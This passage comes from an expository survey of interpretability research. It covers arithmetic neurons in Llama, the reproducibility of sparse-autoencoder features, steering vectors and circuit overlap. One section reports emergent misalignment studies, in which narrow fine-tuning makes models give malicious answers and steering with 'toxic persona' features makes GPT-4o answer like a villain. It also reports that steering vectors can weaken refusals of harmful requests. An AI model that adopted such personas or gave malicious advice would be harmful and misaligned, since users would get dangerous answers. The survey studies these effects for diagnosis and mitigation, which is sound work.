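The 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to addition, and the effect is similar for months. Attention heads still have to bring the numbers to the last token, and later layers have to produce the answer. The rest of the model ran normally in all these tests. Without the 28 neurons, the model still answered 24.1% of plain sums correctly, so other parts must also support the answer.

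The researchers chose the 40% threshold by eye, and it probably excluded some relevant neurons. Keeping only the 28 selected neurons in the MLP caused additional errors, mostly when both numbers were large, so the set may be missing neurons for the slowest circles.

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons for the period-5 circle each add an arrow of a different length and direction. The sum of these arrows points to the phase of 22. The neurons for the other circles do the same at their own periods.

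Each of Llama's gated neurons multiplies a gated dot product by a second dot product, so these neurons are well suited to the trigonometric identities, which require products such as cos A × cos B. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one dot product mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. One of these responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5 and to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

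That neuron is the clearest evidence that the three accounts can describe the same parts of a model. Judging by its inputs, it could be an entry in a lookup table or one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and its output is one of several arrows on a circle.

This result still falls short of what Nanda and colleagues achieved in the small network, where they measured the two weights in the identity and found them nearly equal. On plain sums, each of the 28 neurons responds to both numbers in both of its dot products. Swapping one of the two numbers just before the MLP worked only 62–64% of the time. The model may have started to combine the numbers earlier, and the neurons' exact formula on plain sums remains uncertain.

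Other networks also reuse an adder. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition in which the prompt could state a number directly or assign it to a letter first, as in "c = 17". The same MLP added the numbers in both cases. When they isolated the part of the network that does this, that part alone answered 99.94% of the sums correctly.

### What remains unexplained

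Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February. This is a large gap, because the conversion seems to cause many of the model's mistakes, whereas the part of the behaviour they explain best usually works. Accuracy on months was 100% for sums up to 12, 68.1% for sums from 13 to 24, and 30.8% for sums above 24.

Weekdays fit the account less neatly than months. If Monday is 1, swapping the result of a weekday question into a plain sum produces a number that is 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers call this messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They are confident that it uses the same 28 neurons, because removing them lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 40.8% on weekday questions with offsets of up to seven days.

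The finding also has to be reconciled with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which showed that the circles of days and months affect the answers. The circles would affect the answers under either account if the model reads the starting month from the circle before it adds. Moving August to another month's position would then change the number that goes into the sum, even if the model never rotates anything around the circle.

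A model may arrange the months in a circle for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues' theory, discussed in the previous section, predicts the circle from how often texts mention different months near each other. The circle therefore doesn't show which operation the model performs on the months.

### A reduction without a dictionary

Feucht and colleagues used labelled examples to find the subspaces and train the probes, and examined the model's own neurons to see how it performs the addition. They did not train a sparse dictionary, so finding a simple operation does not always require one.

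This was possible because the researchers could label every question with its month, offset and answer. As Peng and colleagues argue, dictionaries are most useful when nobody knows which variables to look for. Engels and colleagues used one this way and found the circles without labels. The circles are real, but they made rotation seem like the obvious operation, and only tests on the model showed that Llama does something else.

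A supervised search has a corresponding weakness, because it looks only for the variables researchers specify. Feucht and colleagues searched for the answer month and found a subspace that contained a different variable, the sum. They recognised it because plain addition gave them a second task, in which the model outputs the sum. Many behaviours have no such second task, and for those a dictionary may still be the best source of candidate variables.

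## When the features come from the tool and not the model

A sparse dictionary starts out as random numbers, which training then adjusts. If its features reflect only the model, a second dictionary trained from different random numbers should have the same ones. A formula built on the features may not hold for those from a second training run if they depend partly on the run itself.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary, or set of features, with one in another's so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same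 partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Comparing more runs found matches for more features, but only slowly. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

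More training data makes features more reproducible, but much more slowly than it improves the dictionary's other scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries trained on 25 and 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the references did. But with BatchTopK, only 2% of features met Paulo and Belrose's standard at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. With an L1 penalty, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

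The overlap figures were still rising, so more data might have raised them further. But a researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have had a dictionary that shared less than half its features with the reference. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random seed, so agreement between runs with different seeds may be even lower.

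### Different features in the same subspace

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported a larger test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction at least 0.7 similar to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced this unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test did not compare encoders.

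Removing unstable features also did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Automated descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

But the unstable directions lay mostly in a restricted part of the activation space, and the subspace found in one run described the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those of that run. To show how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. New dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring.

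A circle shows why a plane causes trouble. Suppose a model places some quantity on a circle. One dictionary has features that point to 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has features that point to 60°, 180° and 300°. The point at 30° is then

first dictionary: 1.15 × (feature at 0°) + 0.58 × (feature at 120°)

second dictionary: 1.15 × (feature at 60°) + 0.58 × (feature at 300°)

Both sums are exact and use two features. The two dictionaries have the same loss when averaged over the whole circle, so training does not favour either. Their closest directions are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a researcher who matched features at a threshold of 0.7 would conclude that the dictionaries share no features.

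Whether a formula still holds under a different dictionary depends on how the researcher states it. "This head rotates the plane by 30°" is true whichever dictionary led the researcher to the plane, but "The feature at 0° activates the feature at 120°" has no equivalent in a dictionary that contains neither feature. The rotation in line breaking and the circles in addition are formulas of the first kind.

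The evidence from GPT-2 gives such formulas only limited support. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features spanned 59–65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450–500 out of 768. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the variance of any set of directions. Finding such a large subspace again is therefore weak evidence that a particular plane or six-dimensional curve will recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that unstable features in real models may have other causes.

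### How a dictionary covers a curve

As the line-breaking example showed, a dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that are active along all of it, or with many that each cover a stretch. Bhalla and colleagues worked out in April 2026 when the compact solution should appear. If a curve lies in k dimensions, a dictionary captures it when the same k features can rebuild every point to within a small error. They proved that an ideal encoder will do this if k features span the right subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below

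1 / (2k − 1)

For a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is hard to satisfy in a dictionary with many thousands of features.

Bhalla and colleagues then mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, into artificial activations, and varied how many features a dictionary could use at once. Compact groups were most common when it could use about four. With fewer, the dictionary used the same features for unrelated shapes. With many more, several redundant features responded to each point and none was specific to it. The researchers call this *dilution*, and it resembles what they found in Llama-3.1-8B.

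Covering a curve in stretches loses no information, but it can hide a simple operation. Suppose an attention head compares two angles by taking the dot product of their points on a circle. In a compact dictionary, two features for each angle hold its cosine and sine, with an offset to keep the strengths positive. Apart from the offsets, the head's operation is two multiplications and a sum. If the dictionary instead has 12 features for each angle, each covering 30°, there are 144 connections between the two groups. Their sizes follow the rule

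connection between feature i and feature j = cos(30° × (i − j))

A researcher can see this rule only after finding all 24 features and putting them in order. Dilution makes the rule even harder to find, because several features cover each stretch and some of them also respond to other things. The coupling method described earlier worked better for assembling the group than the natural method of looking for features with similar directions, which failed to recover known groups in Llama.

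Interventions on single features can mislead for the same reason. Strengthening one feature moves the activation off the curve instead of along it, so the model may respond badly even if the proposed formula is right. Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason steering with individual features is often unreliable.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary changes its features too. In *feature splitting*, a general feature in a small dictionary gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed one case in Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector. They looked for the feature closest to "begins with a" in dictionaries of different sizes. The table shows how often it was active on inputs with four two-letter beginnings:

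| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary has a general feature for inputs beginning with "a". In the middle dictionary, that feature misses most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which have their own features. The largest dictionary has both the general feature and the narrow ones. A researcher with only the middle dictionary might conclude that the model does not represent the first letter at all.

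In *absorption*, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from earlier work, in which a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may be inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The training objective can reward this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so its activation on "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both features, at a total strength of 2. If the "lion" feature absorbs the first-letter information and points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation by itself at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty, and under a top-k limit it uses one active feature instead of two.

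If the model adds a fixed amount to some score for every word starting with L, a formula based on the general feature's strength would wrongly predict no addition on "lion". The error would come from the dictionary, not the model, but a researcher might take the feature's inactivity on "lion" as evidence that the model treats the word as an exception.

### A theory of atomic features

Splitting suggests that features have no natural size, and that a larger dictionary will always divide them further. Peng and colleagues argue against this. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few *atoms*, drawn from a fixed set that may be far larger than any dictionary. A dictionary with room for m features should then recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. More precisely, they proved that a good enough dictionary recovers an atom whose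 frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. The proof requires the right limit on how many features can be active at once.

On this theory, splitting happens because the dictionary has too few features, and it goes away as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary merges related atoms, a medium one pairs the general atom with each specific one, and a large one separates them all. The "ab" feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary fits this description, since its direction is roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, the general feature no longer disappeared, so the limit on active features may cause more splitting than dictionary size does.

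They tested three predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and another embedding model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

- Features from a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary for Gemini, and 69% for the other model, had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components fitted to the same texts shared at most 15%.
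- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For word beginnings, places and species, features matched the known categories best in the two largest dictionaries, at every level of generality.

The results are good evidence that much of a dictionary does not depend on its size. They also fit the GPT-2 study, where stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. But about 30% of the 4,096 directions did not persist, and the experiments used a single vector for each whole text. Both worked examples take place in the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues leave for later work.

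The theorem also does not obviously apply to feature families, because it assumes that the strengths of active atoms can vary independently. On a curve, a single number determines the strengths of all the features, and features for distant values are never active together, because a line cannot be both 20 and 120 characters long. Peng and colleagues did find small sets of features that traced curves for dates and colours, but their proof does not guarantee that such sets will recur.

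### Comparisons with random dictionaries

If a dictionary's features describe the model, a dictionary made largely of random directions should do much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that on standard tests it often does not.

The researchers began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. These were nearly always the most common features, as the atomic theory would predict. The test is severe, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 14 in their main experiment on a real model.

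For that experiment, they trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and held parts of some dictionaries at their random starting values. In the *soft-frozen* version, each feature's direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. This version came close to full training on every test. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training, on how well descriptions predicted the features' activity, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

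A soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a great deal, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random start and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that start. Among 73,728 random directions in a space of this size, the one closest to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

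Completely frozen directions are a cleaner test, and they did worse. In one kind of SAE, they explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. In another, they scored 0.57–0.62 for changing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. But they matched full training at detecting a concept with one feature, probably because some of the tens of thousands of features will fit any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

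Other researchers mostly agree that the tests have problems. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the most widely used set and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Noël's *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (August 2026) reported that existing tools could not yet distinguish a trained dictionary from a well-matched baseline. Interpretability scores have an even more basic problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

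Trained and random models differ in how reproducible their features are. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random parameters, the feature descriptions still scored well, but few features recurred from one run to the next.

### Comparing what features do

Two features with similar directions can have different effects because they can be active on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the effects directly in two image models. Li ablated a feature from one dictionary, then its partner from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when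 the second dictionary had random directions.

Li also found a cheaper check that needs only the layer where the features are:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. This rule predicted the outcome of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs. Two features with c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1 have an error of 2 − 1.62 = 0.38, so they fail. Whatever the value of r, a pair can pass only if c × ρ is at least 0.87. The usual matching threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low to show that two features are interchangeable in an experiment.

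The comparison must also use the same tokens. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, but Noël found that this token depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B from the same random start, so that their features corresponded. A feature's most active token was the same in two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time. Differences between dictionaries in which features had large effects accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements when features were ablated at each dictionary's own tokens, and for almost none when they were ablated at the same tokens for every dictionary.

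### Checks before relying on a formula

A researcher who can train dictionaries should train at least three with different seeds, and others that vary the size, the limit on active features and the training texts. Matching individual features across dictionaries is not enough, so the researcher should repeat the whole search in each one, from response curves to feature family to curve. They should then measure how much of the variance of the curve from one dictionary lies in the subspace found in another, and compare that with the result for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

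If the overlap is no better than that baseline, the researcher should drop the formula, because it describes only one dictionary. If the curves match but the features do not, the researcher can keep the formula but should drop claims about particular features, including how many there are and where each one peaks. For line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues found similar count features in dictionaries of three sizes, which is better evidence than most studies offer.

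With only one dictionary, a researcher can still estimate which features would recur. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) made such estimates for the small model Pythia-70m, using six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a ranking by how often features are active. Contrary to their expectation, features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur. The share of stable features also varied with the number of features allowed to be active at once. It was 64% with 64 active features and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256, which is half the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream.

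A researcher can check for absorption by listing the inputs on which a general feature ought to be active but is not. If a narrower feature is active on those inputs and its direction contains part of the general one, adding that part back should correct the formula's predictions. If the predictions are still wrong, those inputs are evidence against the formula.

Running the same search on a copy of the model with random parameters shows what the text and the tool can produce by themselves. If a curve also appears there, it is not evidence of anything the model learned. Results from a dictionary with frozen random directions need more careful interpretation, because its activations still come from the trained model. If the search finds the same curve with this dictionary, the curve may be real, but learned features were not needed to find it.

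None of these checks can replace an intervention on the original model with the dictionary removed, like the substitutions in both worked examples. If changing the proposed variable does not change the output as the formula predicts, and a second copy of the variable elsewhere in the model has been ruled out, the researcher should reject the claim even if every dictionary supports it.

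## Whether the method works on other behaviours

Line breaking and addition suit the method unusually well, because a script can compute the right answer and every quantity that leads to it. For many behaviours that people care about more, such as flattery and harmful advice, a script can compute neither. Researchers might still find a simple operation behind such a behaviour by repeating the procedure. They would need to test separately whether a model uses the same operation for different behaviours, as Llama uses its addition neurons for both sums and months.

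### One added vector

For broad behaviours, the simplest candidate for a reduction is a single direction. Researchers find a vector v and *steer* the model by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes:

x′ = x + αv

Here α sets the strength. If a positive α makes the model flatter its users more and a negative α makes it flatter them less, then perhaps the tendency to flatter is just the model's position along v. Researchers have made a similar proposal for refusal, which means declining a request.

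Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

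They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then gave the model 44 prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world, both before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most. Finally, they steered the original model with each of these features, limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment.

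The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also gave an early warning, because its strength rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. This early rise is more convincing evidence than the effect of adding the feature, since the researchers had selected the feature for that effect.

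Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely to give bad advice, so on this account fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them, and the model also adopts their other behaviour. One direction is not enough to describe the result, however. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Each training set also produced its own mixture of bad conduct, and none matched the effect of any single feature. The researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour, and think that improving it may require studying circuits.

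In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. About a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment when added. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Random features from the same candidate pool almost never had such an effect.

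But the features that caused the most misalignment when added were not reliably the best at suppressing it when subtracted. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models. This suggests that misalignment is not simply a position along one direction, because then adding a vector would cause it and subtracting the same vector would remove it. A vector can apparently produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the misaligned model does not use.

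A stronger test is to intervene while the behaviour is forming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a small persona subspace and removed it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

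This is better evidence than steering a finished model, but the removal also stopped Qwen from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. It may have blocked everything Qwen would have learned from that data, not just the spread of the behaviour to other subjects. The result comes from a single model.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find a direction without a dictionary. Anthropic's 2025 study *Persona vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced an automated recipe for this, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers a set of questions under two prompts, one that encourages a trait and one that discourages it. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that miss the threshold on either score. They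 then average the activations over the words of the remaining answers and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of each prompt, so they needed only 100 answers per trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the Anthropic study extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and showed that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

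Later work found that such directions form early in training and persist. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its initial training, and these vectors still steered the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also linked the default assistant character of language models to one direction, and found that some conversations push a model away from that character.

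A vector can strongly affect behaviours other than the one it is named after. Chen and Arditi recommended adding a persona vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this technique on three models. In all three, the hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination. The fine-tuning data had weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage. Tests of general knowledge and coherence did not reveal the side effect. Each result comes from a single run.

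### Why steering does not reveal a mechanism

The line-breaking formula predicts what the model will do on any text from the character count, the line width and the length of the next word, whereas the steering formula takes a number that the researcher chooses. The steering formula does not predict which prompts will move the model along v without intervention, which components write v, or what later layers do with it. Steering therefore supports only one of the three claims in a reduction, that the output depends on the variable, and only weakly, because many different vectors can have the same effect.

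Suppose a model's preference for agreeing with the user is 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two numbers in an activation. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activation raises the preference by 2, and so does adding (0, 2, 0), which is at right angles to the first vector. If only x₁ varies on real text, only the first vector describes what the model normally does, but both steer it equally well.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this. When the model's response is roughly linear and some directions do not affect the output, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given vector. They also used two methods to extract a vector for each of five traits. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their measured effects differed little. The experiment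 is weaker evidence than the proof, because any two vectors would score alike if neither had much effect.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) give a more practical example in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They used existing vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) to make models agree less with users' stated opinions. On average, these vectors achieved 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

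The Qwen figure overstates the role vectors' effect, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in that model. Random vectors had almost no effect on Gemma, so the role vectors did something specific there. Two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when Kelkar and colleagues steered towards them, but in Qwen when they steered away. This would be strange if the vectors worked through the role's meaning. The small cosine similarities don't prove that there are several mechanisms, because vectors that differ where researchers add them may still lead to the same computation later in the model.

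Random vectors are also a weak control because they can't reveal whether a vector changes the behaviour it is named after only by changing a whole group of related behaviours. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested for this by comparing vectors for two rival frameworks: Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They steered three models on moral dilemmas and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

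When the researchers asked for one framework in the prompt, that framework's score rose and the other's fell, shifting the difference between the two scores by 0.75 to 1. The two vectors had nearly the same effect on each score, differing by at most a few hundredths. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

The reason is visible when each vector is written as a sum of two parts:

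Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

The shared part, s, resembles the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one, and d distinguishes the two vectors. If s were (4, 0) and d were (0, 1), the vectors would be (4, 1) and (4, −1), and d would make up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the real models, it made up 5–8%. Even steering along d alone, at the size it has in these vectors, had only about a tenth of the selective effect of a prompt. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test, as each moved answers towards its own tone. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, but 24 more gave the same result.

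Xu and Sun's rival vector is a control for steering, just as a deliberately wrong formula is a control for a reduction. Without it, they would have seen a Kantian vector make answers more Kantian and could have concluded that they had found the model's Kantian direction.

### Behaviours that have resisted a formula

Neither persona study ends with an equation like the ones for line breaking or addition. One obstacle is that nobody knows which quantity to vary. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations at each of 150 character counts, and the averages traced a curve. For sycophancy, a researcher usually has only two sets of answers, one with the trait and one without, and the difference between two averages is always a single vector. If Gurnee and colleagues had labelled lines only as short or long, they would also have found one direction and missed the curve. So the success of the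 persona recipe isn't evidence that traits are one-dimensional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a shift along one direction may be too simple to approximate what the model does, which would explain why steering fails on many individual prompts.

Measurements of the behaviour are also coarse. Nadaf's judge, another language model, used only about ten different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and the reported share of misaligned answers mostly depended on how often it gave one of them. Such a coarse measure makes it hard to test a formula that predicts a gradual change.

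Long answers cause a different problem, because attribution graphs and the formulas in the worked examples explain the score of only one next token. A piece of bad advice may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. Many of Wang and colleagues' ten features stay active over long passages, and the tokens on which they are most active have no obvious connection to the features' meanings. Tracing one token would show little of how such a feature affects the answer.

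Nadaf worked around this by writing out a bad and a good answer to each question in advance and measuring which the model found more probable:

margin = average log-probability of the bad answers − average log-probability of the good answers

By this measure, the first step of training on insecure code pushed Qwen towards bad answers more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. When the trained models wrote their own answers, the order was, if anything, reversed, with 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers after the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching material. A formula for the margin would therefore not have explained how the trained models behaved.

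A single word can also cover several behaviours. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fall into two clusters. Probes trained on one cluster worked well there and poorly on the other, so sycophancy might need two formulas. For some traits, the standard recipe finds no direction, although *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a related fine-tuned model can supply one.

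These obstacles don't prove that broad behaviours lack a simple mechanism. If a researcher found a variable that rises and falls with flattery and that a script could set, they could start the usual procedure with that variable.

### Whether different tasks use the same parts

When a reduction succeeds, the model might use the same operation for other tasks too. The obvious check is whether those tasks depend on the same *circuit*, the set of model parts that a behaviour needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested how informative this check is, using five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, working out which of two people receives an object, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

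For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used an attribution method to pick the most important 10% of parts as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. They measured *consistency*, which is how much of each example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured *specificity*, which is how much more performance on a task drops when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

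When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent but not specific. The median consistency was 88.6%, but ablating a task's own circuit cost it only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than ablating another task's. Circuits of single neurons had the opposite pattern, with a median consistency of 3.9% and a difference of 29.4 points. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also tried features from sparse autoencoders:

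| Parts of the circuit in Gemma-2-2B | Average consistency | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The losses in the table are percentages of each task's normal accuracy. The feature circuits had a tenth as many parts as the neuron circuits and did about as well. Their advantage in consistency came mostly from addition, where their consistency was 41%, compared with 4% for the neuron circuits.

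The task about two people shows that a behaviour can depend on different features in different examples. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own most important features greatly lowered the score of the correct name. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. A formula for this task would have to refer to something more abstract than particular features, such as which name appears only once.

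Overlap between circuits is hard to interpret. Addition and science questions share many whole MLPs, but this need not mean that they share a method, since nearly every task may need those MLPs. Low overlap between neurons need not mean that the methods differ, because even examples of one task have few neurons in common. Overlap also depends on the attribution method. Two attribution methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and MLPs with an overlap of 0.23, while one of them gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks required a long answer.

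### Moving activations between cyclic tasks

A more direct check is to take activations from one task and test whether they work in another. Desai and Pendharkar (2026) did this in *Artificial Unintelligence?* with nine sequences that repeat or the prompt treats as repeating, such as months, weekdays, musical notes and letters of the alphabet. They asked models to move one or two steps forwards or backwards, for example to name the month after April.

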